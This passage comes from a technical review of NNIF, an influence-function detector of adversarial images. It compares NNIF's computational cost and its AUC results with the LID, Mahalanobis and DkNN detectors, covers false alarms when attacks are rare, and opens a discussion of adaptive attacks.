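| Both groups of distances | 86.74 | 97.54 | 99.82 | 98.81 |
| All four groups | 87.75 | 97.67 | 99.82 | 99.05 |

The distances to helpful examples account for most of the combined detector's performance. On DeepFool they reach 99.79% alone, and the other three groups together add 0.03 points. Because DeepFool makes only small changes, its images probably end up like the attacked point in the example, just over the line and far from the examples that support the new prediction. On FGSM the same distances reach only 84.19% alone, and the other groups add about three and a half points.

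Harmful ranks perform close to chance on every attack except DeepFool. Cohen and colleagues explain that the most harmful training images nearly always belong to a different class from the predicted one, so their ranks are high whether or not the input is normal. Helpful ranks are useful alone but add little once the detector also uses the distances.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a user could drop the logistic regression and set a threshold on the helpful distances. An attacker would then have no detector parameters to steal. Detection would be almost as good on DeepFool but a few points worse on FGSM.

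The experiment shows only that ranks add little to distances. It does not show that influence is unimportant, because every row of the table uses influence to choose which training images to measure the distance to.

Cohen and colleagues don't compare NNIF with a detector that measures distances to training images chosen without influence, such as the *M* nearest images of the predicted class or *M* random images of that class. The most helpful images for a prediction of "cat" are mostly cats, so their distances partly measure how far the input lies from cats in general. If random cats worked as well, the influence calculation would be unnecessary. The paper does compare NNIF with detectors that use only the embedding space, but those detectors differ from NNIF in several ways.

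The software settings also raise doubts about how much the full influence function contributes. In *calc hvp*, the LiSSA iteration that approximates the inverse Hessian runs for 49 steps on validation images and only 5 on test images, which is too few for it to converge. With these settings and Darkon's default damping, a fully converged calculation would let the parameters move six times as far in a flat direction as in one with curvature 10. The ratio is only about 2.5 after 49 steps and 1.13 after 5.

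At 5 steps, the approximate inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix except in very steep directions, so the influence score is close to a plain dot product of gradients. If Cohen and colleagues ran 10 steps to match the 10,000 images they report, the ratio would still be only about 1.3. NNIF's results therefore support comparing gradient similarity with distance, but they are much weaker evidence that a detector needs accurate estimates of the effects of retraining.

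Tonni and Dras (2023), in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*, compared the two signals more directly. They adapted NNIF to the language model BERT, which they trained to judge whether a film review is positive and, in a second task called MultiNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attacks introduced spelling mistakes or replaced words with synonyms.

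For each of 1,000 texts, one experiment compared the 100 most influential training examples for the normal version with the 100 for the attacked version. The examples were mapped to two dimensions, and a classifier was trained to separate the two sets. The same was done with nearest neighbours. If an attack moves a text into a different part of the training data, the two sets should be easy to separate.

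| Task and attack | Accuracy with influential examples | Accuracy with nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, spelling | 68.8% | 56.3% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | 78.1% | 56.4% |
| MultiNLI, spelling | 64.0% | 56.3% |
| MultiNLI, synonyms | 56.0% | 56.3% |

In three of the four cases, the attack changed the influential examples much more than the neighbours. This is the best evidence here that influence contains information that proximity lacks. But a detector receives only one version of an input, so a difference between the original and attacked versions doesn't show that it could detect the attack. If the influence scores used the predicted label, the influential examples would also change simply because the prediction had changed.

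Tonni and Dras found that their detector for text generally improved as *M* grew towards 500, whereas 30 was sometimes the best value for images. They say the reason is unclear.

Individual cases suggest that helpful training examples in text are often far from the input. For one attacked sentence pair that NNIF caught, the three most helpful of 6,000 training examples ranked 2,185th, 4,956th and 5,473rd by distance. For another that it missed, they ranked 2,373rd, 4,706th and 925th. A random example would rank around 3,000th on average, so a few distant examples are not enough to reveal an attack, and the detector has to learn from many examples at once.

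### The cost of one query

A nearest-neighbour search is fast because it reuses the stored training embeddings. Each new input needs only one run through the network and 49,000 distance calculations.

Influence takes far more computation. Every new input needs its own inverse-Hessian calculation, followed by one influence score for each training example. Neosapience's code saves the inverse-Hessian result for reuse if the same input is queried again, but it recomputes the training gradients for every query, one image at a time.

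The settings in *calc hvp* allow a rough estimate of the computation required. For one validation image, the inverse-Hessian step goes through 49,000 sampled training images, and the scoring step computes 49,000 gradients. Together, they take about as much computation as two passes through the training set. The network trained for 200 passes, so scoring 100 images takes about as much computation as training it did. Fitting a detector for one attack requires scoring nearly 2,000 images, which takes about as much computation as 20 training runs.

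Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that NNIF needs to become much faster before anyone could deploy it, especially where decisions must be immediate. According to a comment in *calc hvp*, running the inverse-Hessian step on a GPU is much faster, but this does not reduce the number of scores to compute.

### Scoring a random sample

To make their experiments feasible, Cohen and colleagues scored only 10,000 randomly chosen training images for each test image, which they call a coarse approximation. When they fitted the detector, they scored all 49,000 training images for each validation image, so sampling cut the number of scores per image by about 80%.

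Sampling 10,000 of the 49,000 images changes what the features mean. The sample will contain only about one in five of the most helpful images, so its top 200 will extend to roughly the 1,000th most helpful image overall. Ranks also shrink, because an image that ranks 500th among 49,000 will rank about 100th among 10,000. Cohen and colleagues do not mention rescaling the ranks, so the logistic regression may have been trained on ranks on one scale and then applied to ranks on another.

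The AUC would hardly reveal this problem, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the test inputs, and all of them went through the same shortcut. But a user has to choose a threshold, and one chosen on validation images might give a different false positive rate on new images. The simple remedy is to use samples of the same size in both stages, as Tonni and Dras did with 6,000 training examples. They still found the method so slow that they limited their experiments to 10,000 texts, half of them attacked.

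With the shortcut, NNIF scored well even though each test left out most of the truly influential images, so it does not depend on finding particular training images. A broad sample of helpful ones seems to be enough. This makes the missing comparison with random images of the predicted class more important.

### Searching only among near neighbours

Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, proposed a different way to reduce the number of scores. They worked with MultiNLI, which has about 390,000 training examples, and a version of BERT in which they trained 14.7 million parameters. Finding the most influential examples for one input took more than two hours. They made three changes:

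1. Find the *k* nearest neighbours of the input in the final embedding, and compute influence only for those.
2. Use very small batches in the inverse-Hessian calculation, and average a few repeats to reduce the noise.
3. Run the repeats in parallel on several graphics processors.

With *k* = 1,000, the shortlist alone cut the time to about 11 minutes. Adding the faster inverse-Hessian calculation cut it to about 3 minutes, and using four processors cut it to about a minute and a half, more than 80 times as fast as the original.

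Guo and colleagues found that the fast influence values had correlations of over 95% with the full ones. When they removed the examples that FastIF identified as helpful or harmful and retrained the model, the loss changed about as much as it did with the full search. For their purposes, such as correcting a model's errors, it is enough to find some influential examples quickly.

The correlation covers only examples on the shortlist, so a high value does not show that the shortlist contains the most influential examples. Guo and colleagues measured this separately and found that a shortlist of 50,000 neighbours contained about 60% of the most influential examples, and one of 5,000 contained about 20%. Random shortlists of those sizes would contain about 15% and 1.5%.

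In these figures, the neighbours include far more influential examples than chance would predict, so influence and proximity overlap. But the overlap can be loose. On ordinary, unattacked text, about 80% of the most influential examples lay outside the nearest 5,000, which make up just over 1% of the data. NNIF assumes that a normal input's influential examples are among its near neighbours, which is only partly true here.

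A more basic problem with the shortlist is that NNIF looks for helpful examples far from the input, but FastIF removes distant examples before it computes any influence. With *k* = 1,000, every helpful example it finds is among the 1,000 nearest of 390,000, whether the input is normal or not.

Suppose that, in the example with five training points, a shortlist keeps only the two nearest neighbours. These are A and B for both inputs. For the normal input, the helpful ranks are 2 and 1, as before. For the attacked input, D and E never receive a score, and A and B are both harmful, though A is less so. A detector that takes the two lowest scores as "most helpful" would record A and then B, giving helpful ranks of 2 and 1, the same as for the normal input.

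The distances would still differ, at 1.20 and 1.00 for the attacked input against 0.22 and 0.10 for the normal one. But these are the distances to the nearest neighbours, which a detector could measure without computing influence. Tonni and Dras rejected FastIF because NNIF needs influence and proximity to provide separate information about the input. They did not test how much the shortlist would reduce accuracy, and a long shortlist might preserve part of the signal.

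A random sample does not have this problem, because it leaves out near and distant examples at the same rate. The most helpful examples in the sample can therefore still be far away.

NNIF could use FastIF's other two changes, but they would save little time. Most of the original two hours or more was spent scoring the training examples, the step that the shortlist shortened. Without the shortlist, that step would take just as long even with a faster inverse-Hessian calculation.

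Cohen and colleagues suggest another approach but have not tested it. The detector would store a list of each training example's typical influence on each class, then average the lists of the input's nearest neighbours. A query would take about as long as a neighbour search. This approach would not find distant helpful examples either, but it could show whether the neighbours usually support the predicted class.

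### Faster methods from 2026

It would be better to compute NNIF's training gradients once and store them, since they do not depend on the input. But for a network with a million parameters, 49,000 gradients would take up nearly 200 gigabytes, and each query would have to read them all.

In each layer, the gradient for one training example is a matrix. LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, compresses this matrix by shrinking it with a random projection, then approximating the result as the product of one column and one row. If the shrunken matrix is 100 by 100, the approximation reduces 10,000 numbers to 200. For the Hessian, LoRIF keeps only the main directions in which gradients vary across the training set.

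LoRIF still scores every training example, so it can find the most helpful ones wherever they are in the embedding. In one test, it scored 233,000 training examples for each of 1,000 queries in 7 seconds. LoGRA, an earlier method that stores the projected gradients without the second stage of compression, took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading data.

These 7 seconds produced 233 million scores. Cohen and colleagues needed at most 200 million to test NNIF against one attack on CIFAR-10, because they scored 10,000 training images for each of up to 10,000 normal and 10,000 attacked images. The computation that made NNIF impractical in 2020 may therefore no longer be a serious obstacle, apart from one initial pass to compute the gradients.

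The comparison is approximate because Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on language models, and a convolutional image classifier might not compress as well. Compression also introduces errors, but Li and colleagues found that they could offset these with a larger projection, which LoRIF's smaller storage makes practical. A detector that works with five steps of LiSSA can probably tolerate some error in its influence scores.

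*Influcoder* (2026) trains a small encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector, to reproduce the influence rankings of a larger language model. A query then compares two vectors and needs no gradients. The method is intended for filtering out toxic training data and tracing factual claims to their sources.

Like FastIF's shortlist, this approach turns the search for influence into a search for nearby vectors, but the encoder has its own embedding, which it learns from influence rankings. An example could be close to the input in that embedding and far away in the classifier's, so NNIF could still measure the mismatch. However, an encoder trained on ordinary inputs may give wrong rankings for adversarial ones, which are the inputs a detector is meant to find.

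The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares the input with fewer examples, using a trusted set instead of the training set. It samples many slightly different versions of the model's parameters and records each version's loss on the input and on each trusted example. If the losses rise and fall together, the model probably handles the input the same way it handles those examples. If the input's loss varies independently of all the trusted examples' losses, the detector flags the input as suspicious.

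The computation per query depends on the number of trusted examples and sampled models, not on the size of the training set. Unlike NNIF, the method works without access to the training data. It also doesn't measure distances in the embedding, so it replaces NNIF's comparison rather than speeding it up.

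## Does it beat detectors that use only the embedding space?

Calculating influence for every input is worth the extra time only if faster detectors do worse. Cohen and colleagues compared NNIF with three methods from 2018 that use only the positions of an input's activations and don't need gradients for the training images.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as a sign of attack. LID is the dimension of the data around an input, measured by how quickly the number of training examples within some distance of the input grows as that distance increases. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by about four (2²) if the examples lie on a flat sheet and by about eight (2³) if they fill a solid, so the LID is 2 for the sheet and 3 for the solid.

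More precisely, let *F*(*r*) be the share of examples within distance *r* of the input, and *F*′(*r*) its slope. LID is the value that *r* × *F*′(*r*) / *F*(*r*) approaches as *r* shrinks to zero. The usual estimate needs only the distances *r*₁ to *r*ₖ to the *k* nearest neighbours:

LID ≈ −1 / (average of log(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ) over the *k* neighbours)

Four neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 give an LID estimate of 1.0, while four at 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 give 3.5. A high LID therefore means that the nearest neighbours are all about equally far away.

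Ma and colleagues expect attacks to raise LID because normal images lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. An attack can change every pixel, so it usually pushes the image slightly off that surface. The image's neighbours then come from more than one part of the data and together span more dimensions. In the paper's example, a normal and an adversarial point each have 50 neighbours at the same average distance, so density can't separate them, but their LIDs are about 1.5 and 4.4 respectively.

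Their detector estimates LID at every layer and passes the results to a logistic regression. To save time, it looks for neighbours in a random batch of 100 normal images. The regression learns to treat images with random noise as normal, so that it doesn't simply detect noise.

LID depends only on the ratios between distances. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged, so an input far from all the training data can look normal. LID also ignores labels, so it cannot show that an input's neighbours belong to a class other than the predicted one. NNIF could detect both problems, because it uses the distances themselves and influence depends on labels.

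LID was also ineffective against adversarial examples made on a different network, as Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. Cohen and colleagues attacked only the network they were protecting, so their results don't show whether NNIF shares this weakness.

### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model the embeddings of each class as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Each class *c* has its own mean, *μ*_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix, *Σ*, which describes how widely embeddings spread around their class means in each direction. An input with embedding *f*(*x*) gets the score

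*M*(*x*) = max over *c* of −(*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*_c)

This score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean, so a low score is suspicious. The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its usual spread. If embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction but 25 in the second. Squared Euclidean distance would increase by 0.25 in both cases.

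The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical support. When classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix, the formula for each class's probability has the same form as the network's last layer. This doesn't prove that real embeddings are Gaussian, but Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the closest mean was about as accurate as the network.

The detector refines its basic score in two ways. Before scoring an input, it shifts the input's pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, which tends to separate normal from abnormal inputs. It also takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights from a logistic regression.

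The means and covariance retain almost nothing about individual training examples. An unusual image that the network fits badly may strongly influence some predictions, yet it barely moves its class mean. The score is also computed without the predicted class. *Mahalanobis* detection may not need classes at all, since *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version without separate classes detected adversarial examples about as well. The distance may therefore detect unusual combinations of features, whatever the class.

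The Mahalanobis distance also partly resembles the influence function. For the last layer's weights, the Hessian contains the same kinds of products of embedding entries as the covariance matrix, so its inverse also magnifies directions in which the data varies little. NNIF's software stops the inverse-Hessian calculation so early that it loses most of this effect, and NNIF then measures Euclidean distances. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Mahalanobis distances would improve their detector.

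### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) is the method of Papernot and McDaniel, which counts how many of an input's neighbours have labels that disagree with the prediction. For an input *x* and a candidate label *j*, the count is

*α*(*x*, *j*) = number of neighbours with a label other than *j*, added up over all layers

To judge whether a count is unusually high, DkNN also computes counts for a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on. The support for label *j* is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as *α*(*x*, *j*). If only 2% of them have at least that many disagreeing neighbours, the support is 0.02. DkNN predicts the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's credibility.

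Cohen and colleagues turned Papernot and McDaniel's credibility measure into a trained attack detector by fitting a logistic regression to the support values. They used only the last embedding because using all layers gave very poor results, even though checking every layer was central to the original method.

On CIFAR-10, their best values of *k* were between 4,800 and 5,000, close to the number of training images in each class (about 4,900). With so many neighbours, the count depends on where the input lies relative to a whole class, not on its immediate surroundings. For JSMA, the best value was the largest they tried, so a wider search might have helped.

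DkNN gives every neighbour one vote, regardless of its distance or how much the network learned from it. An input far from all the data can therefore still get a unanimous vote. Using influence would give more weight to the examples that affect the prediction, and NNIF would also record how far away they are.

### The three methods on one small example

The dog-and-cat example with five training points shows how much these methods can do without influence functions. The table uses three neighbours for LID and two for DkNN, and the Mahalanobis column gives the squared distance to the closest class mean.

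| Input | LID | Mahalanobis | Neighbours that disagree with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal dog at (1.0, 1.1) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 of 2 |
| Attacked dog at (−0.2, 1.1), just past the boundary | 7.1 | 8.6 | 2 of 2 |
| Attacked dog at (−1.4, 2.0), among the cats | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0 of 2 |

All three clearly flag the attack that stops just past the boundary, but none clearly flags the one that goes further. NNIF succeeded and failed on the same attacks. Theory alone can't show whether influence improves detection, so it has to be tested experimentally.

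### Results when the attack is known

Cohen and colleagues used the same 34-layer networks (ResNet-34), data splits and correctly classified images for all four detectors. They trained a separate version of each detector for every attack and tuned its settings on the validation images. DkNN had less data for this because a third of those images went into its calibration set.

These are the AUC scores, in per cent, when LID, Mahalanobis and NNIF use all layers and DkNN uses the last embedding:

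| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 87.81 | 95.37 | 95.82 | 96.88 | 86.83 | 85.20 |
| | LID | 98.18 | 95.74 | 95.80 | 97.82 | 93.24 | 83.46 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.80 | 99.56 | 97.49 | 96.48 | 94.74 | 89.41 |
| | NNIF | 99.96 | 99.50 | 99.32 | 99.50 | 98.31 | 95.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | DkNN | 93.65 | 83.46 | 76.71 | 93.77 | 73.78 | 78.42 |
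| | LID | 92.33 | 78.63 | 51.61 | 67.83 | 73.71 | 51.11 |
| | Mahalanobis | 99.87 | 96.44 | 62.05 | 74.43 | 78.53 | 62.93 |
| | NNIF | 99.96 | 97.50 | 77.17 | 96.51 | 96.60 | 74.86 |
| SVHN | DkNN | 85.24 | 94.61 | 91.13 | 95.15 | 79.07 | 84.77 |
| | LID | 99.92 | 97.06 | 93.90 | 95.82 | 80.12 | 87.86 |
| | Mahalanobis | 100.00 | 99.91 | 97.92 | 99.18 | 94.47 | 95.77 |
| | NNIF | 100.00 | 99.76 | 99.06 | 99.59 | 96.18 | 97.40 |

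NNIF has the highest score in 14 of the 18 cases and ties for the highest in one more. Its largest lead is on CIFAR-100 with PGD, where it scores 96.60% against 78.53% for Mahalanobis, the next best. Its other leads are all under six points, and several are under one. It trails DkNN on CIFAR-100 with EAD, at 74.86% against 78.42%. The tables give no error ranges, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

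With the last embedding alone, NNIF leads in 11 of the 18 cases:

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NNIF | 87.75 | 97.67 | 99.82 | 99.05 | 94.01 | 88.06 |
| | Mahalanobis | 96.80 | 98.95 | 96.49 | 96.96 | 92.91 | 85.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | NNIF | 87.23 | 86.63 | 84.20 | 94.58 | 83.09 | 72.42 |
| | Mahalanobis | 83.90 | 90.20 | 62.05 | 71.60 | 72.46 | 61.65 |
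| SVHN | NNIF | 91.06 | 98.29 | 97.11 | 98.68 | 92.46 | 93.72 |
| | Mahalanobis | 98.14 | 99.15 | 96.07 | 98.26 | 90.41 | 92.95 |

NNIF does best on DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD for all three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN). DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images probably stop near the decision boundary, where NNIF works best. On FGSM, Mahalanobis is clearly better than NNIF for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and DkNN is best for CIFAR-100.

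More layers do not always help. On CIFAR-100 with DeepFool, NNIF's score falls from 84.20% with the last embedding to 77.17% with all layers. Overfitting is a likely cause, since NNIF adds 160 features per layer here, compared with one for LID and Mahalanobis. Cohen and colleagues also had only about 700 of the 1,000 validation images left after discarding the misclassified ones.

This difference in features also makes NNIF's lead harder to interpret, because a logistic regression given hundreds of distances can adapt to an attack in ways that one given a single score per layer can't. This is another reason to compare NNIF with a detector that uses distances to training images chosen without influence functions.

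### Results when the attack is new

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each detector on FGSM alone and tested it on the other five attacks. These are the AUC scores for CIFAR-10:

| Detector and layers | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN, last embedding | 94.89 | 95.21 | 96.76 | 85.10 | 83.28 |
| LID, last embedding | 94.67 | 95.43 | 97.66 | 90.29 | 82.52 |
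| LID, all layers | 91.70 | 84.51 | 91.67 | 85.62 | 70.85 |
| Mahalanobis, last embedding | 98.95 | 95.03 | 89.57 | 91.39 | 68.87 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 96.11 | 86.25 | 85.17 | 84.24 | 68.30 |
| NNIF, last embedding | 94.81 | 97.98 | 98.98 | 93.94 | 86.95 |
| NNIF, all layers | 92.76 | 79.84 | 84.44 | 81.66 | 70.02 |

NNIF transfers well when it uses the last embedding, with the highest score in 12 of 15 cases across the three datasets. The three exceptions are all on JSMA. When it uses all layers, it has the highest score in only 4 of 15 cases, all on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 with DeepFool, it drops to 79.84%, compared with 95.21% for DkNN.

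This is probably because FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount, which leaves traces in the early layers that other attacks do not. Adding those layers raises NNIF's score on FGSM from 87.75% to 99.96%, so the regression evidently relies on them, and they make it less accurate on other attacks.

NNIF's best results on known and new attacks therefore come from different versions of the detector. The version that uses only the last embedding is the better choice for someone who expects unfamiliar attacks, although it scores lower on FGSM. It still has an advantage over NNIF's rivals, but on known attacks that advantage is smaller and less consistent than the all-layer version's.

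Detectors that don't use influence functions also have difficulty detecting attacks they weren't trained on. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to detect attacks from the activations of five layers. When they trained it on FGSM, it scored 93.70% on DeepFool for CIFAR-10 but only 64.88% for CIFAR-100. When they trained it on EAD for CIFAR-100, it scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on AutoAttack, a newer suite of attacks.

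### How far do the rivals' scores vary?

Wang and colleagues also compared their detector with NNIF, LID, Mahalanobis and DkNN, using the same type of network and the same datasets as Cohen and colleagues. Their paper isn't an independent test of NNIF. They say they kept NNIF's original settings because retraining it would take too long, and the NNIF scores they print match the 2020 scores to two decimal places. They had trained new networks, so rerunning NNIF would be very unlikely to give the same figures. They give no NNIF scores for AutoAttack, for the second settings of FGSM, JSMA and PGD, or for a second type of network.

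They did rerun the other three detectors, and some scores changed a lot. The table shows the AUC scores that Lee and colleagues (2018), Cohen and colleagues (2020), and Wang and colleagues (2023) reported for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34.

| Detector and attack | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID, DeepFool | 71.95 | 51.61 | 61.05 |
| LID, Carlini-Wagner | 78.67 | 67.83 | 99.34 |
| Mahalanobis, DeepFool | 85.26 | 62.05 | 65.99 |
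| Mahalanobis, Carlini-Wagner | 91.77 | 74.43 | 97.95 |
| DkNN, DeepFool | – | 76.71 | 75.90 |
| DkNN, Carlini-Wagner | – | 93.77 | 74.55 |

NNIF scored 96.51% on the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was well ahead of LID and Mahalanobis in 2020 but is behind both of the 2023 figures. On DeepFool, it scored 77.17%, below the 85.26% that Lee and colleagues first reported for Mahalanobis. Transfer results for Mahalanobis also differ between papers. When trained on FGSM, it scored 90.96% on the Carlini-Wagner attack in Lee and colleagues' experiments but 53.72% in Cohen and colleagues'.

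None of this proves that anyone made a mistake, because the three networks classified 78%, 68% and 75% of normal CIFAR-100 images correctly, and the researchers used different software and settings for the attacks. Attack strength alone could matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner attack reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero, while Cohen and colleagues' version succeeded on 94% of test images and their EAD attack succeeded on only 48%.

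Still, the same detector's score can change by more than 30 points between papers, which is more than NNIF's largest lead in the 2020 comparison. That comparison tested the detectors on the same attacked images, so its ranking is meaningful. The ranking may not hold for other networks or attack settings, and only rerunning NNIF could show whether it does. Tonni and Dras reran NNIF, but on text.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that a trained classifier can extract much of the same information as NNIF from the last embedding, without influence functions. They trained their detector on only the output of the network's final block, which it averages into a vector much like the last embedding. On DeepFool, it scored 97.66% for CIFAR-10, 97.62% for SVHN and 88.90% for CIFAR-100, while NNIF with the last embedding scored 99.82%, 97.11% and 84.20%. The networks and attacked images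 differ, so these scores don't show which method is better.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the 2018 methods as benchmarks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compares a new detector with LID and Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The new detector matches or exceeds them in simpler settings, such as FGSM on CIFAR-10, but does worse than Mahalanobis on CIFAR-100 with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix with many dimensions and classes.

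Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for inconsistencies between layers. Using only normal images, they train small networks to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from the last embedding. If an attack disturbs the usual relation between layers, the reconstruction should be poor. They combine this with a second test of whether slight changes to the image change the prediction more than usual. The detector is trained without adversarial examples, which avoids the transfer problem in its training, and it doesn't search the training set, which avoids most of NNIF's computation.

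*GradID* (2025) is closer to NNIF because it estimates the intrinsic dimension of gradients instead of activations. It detected at least 92.7% of adversarial images for every attack tested on CIFAR-10, but this is a detection rate at a fixed threshold, so it isn't comparable with an AUC. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, which uses influence without embedding distances, describes its evidence on adversarial images as preliminary.

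*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. The detector rejects an input if the leading class is so slightly ahead that a small alteration could have put it there. For networks with a known limit, this provably catches every successful attack up to a chosen L2 size. Allowing for larger attacks causes more false alarms, because the detector then rejects more normal images near a boundary.

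These detectors protect different networks, and their developers report different measures, so the results do not show how the detectors rank against NNIF or one another. But they demonstrate several ways to detect attacks without scoring the influence of every training image. Whether any of these detectors withstands an attacker who knows the method is a separate question.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

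The AUC scores come from tests in which adversarial images are about as common as normal ones. In use they would usually be much rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal inputs, and one input in 10,000 is adversarial. Out of a million inputs:

- 100 are adversarial, and the detector catches 95 of them.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector flags 49,995 of them.
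- The detector raises 50,090 alarms in total, of which 95, or about 0.2%, are real.

These figures are realistic for a good detector. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector caught 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner attacks when it accepted 95% of normal images, while LID caught 82.9%.

The table shows the share of alarms that would be real if a detector could keep catching 95% of attacks at lower false positive rates:

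| Share of inputs that are adversarial | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.7% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.7% |

If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector needs a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. AUC is a poor measure of performance at that rate. NNIF could have its AUC of 99.50% on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini-Wagner attack even if it caught no attacks at that rate.

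The test sets are also too small to measure such a low rate. Cohen and colleagues had about 9,200 normal CIFAR-10 test images after discarding the misclassified ones, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.01%. Setting the threshold also requires many normal images. Yun and colleagues set theirs from the scores of normal images, and with *n* images their rule can't guarantee a false positive rate below 1/(*n* + 1). Guaranteeing a rate of 0.01% therefore requires at least 9,999 normal images, about ten times as many as the NNIF validation sets contain. Yun and colleagues study low false positive rates, and they point out that earlier work often left out the choice of threshold for the whole system.

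A 5% false-alarm rate may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second, automatic check, but having a person do 50,000 reviews to find 95 attacks would rarely be practical. Attackers may send many adversarial inputs within a short time, and an alarm during that period would be more likely to indicate a real attack.

### Attacks or ordinary mistakes?

Another reason to doubt that the published scores would carry over to real use is that Cohen and colleagues discarded misclassified normal images. A detector that perfectly identified misclassified images, without using any information about attacks, would therefore get an AUC of 100% on their normal and successfully attacked images.

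It makes sense to discard images that the network already gets wrong, because an attack is meant to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Ma and colleagues discarded them too. They used noisy images to check that the detector doesn't confuse attacks with random noise, but this doesn't test whether it can tell attacks from ordinary mistakes.

Detectors that use only the embedding will probably confuse some normal examples with attacked ones. In the dog-and-cat example, a normal photograph of an unusual dog might have the embedding (−0.2, 1.1). The network would classify it as a cat, just like the attacked photograph at that point. LID, Mahalanobis and DkNN would give both photographs the same scores if they used only this embedding. NNIF could separate them only if influence reflected a difference in earlier layers.

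The effect on false alarms could be large. Cohen and colleagues' networks misclassify 8% of normal test images on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CIFAR-100. If a detector flagged 5% of the correctly classified images and 60% of the misclassified ones, its overall false positive rate would be about 9% on CIFAR-10 and about 23% on CIFAR-100. The 60% is an assumption, because the paper gives no such figure.

Flagging ordinary mistakes would help some users. A driverless car should be cautious about a misread stop sign whether or not someone has tampered with it. But a security team that treats each alarm as evidence of an attacker would waste much of its time. A detector that mainly finds mistakes should also be compared with simpler methods for estimating whether a prediction is wrong.

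Cohen and colleagues may already have the data to show how well NNIF separates attacks from ordinary mistakes. They plotted the distances to helpful examples for attacked images and for correctly classified and misclassified normal images, but reported no detection scores for the misclassified group. An AUC for attacked images against misclassified normal images would measure the separation. The same test would be informative for Mahalanobis, because *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* argues that its score does not depend on the network's confidence in its prediction. If so, Mahalanobis might separate attacks from ordinary mistakes better than a detector that depends on how well the training data supports the predicted class.

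## Can an attacker who knows the detector evade it?

The scores so far come from attacks that were not designed to avoid detection. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the detector works and optimises the altered image to fool both the detector and the network. Cohen and colleagues ran one adaptive attack against NNIF and concluded that the detector is robust, but the attack had several weaknesses and the results were more mixed than their conclusion suggests.

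### The test of NNIF

In the paper's white-box test, the attacker knows everything except the detector's parameters. Cohen and colleagues added a term to the Carlini-Wagner attack that rewards keeping the altered image's embedding close to the training examples that were most helpful for the original image. NNIF relies on normal images lying near their helpful examples, so an altered image that stays near them might pass as normal.

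The test covered only the last embedding, and NNIF used only the ranks and distances of helpful examples. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent for NNIF and the three other detectors. The "attack fails" column gives the share of images on which the attack did not change the network's correct prediction.

| Dataset and attack | Attack fails | NNIF | NNIF, distances only | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis |
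|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.54 | 91.95 | 91.96 | 93.45 | 91.43 | 90.70 |
| CIFAR-10, adaptive | 13.69 | 90.81 | 90.91 | 90.99 | 89.74 | 92.29 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.10 | 85.42 | 74.09 | 87.42 | 61.37 | 64.16 |
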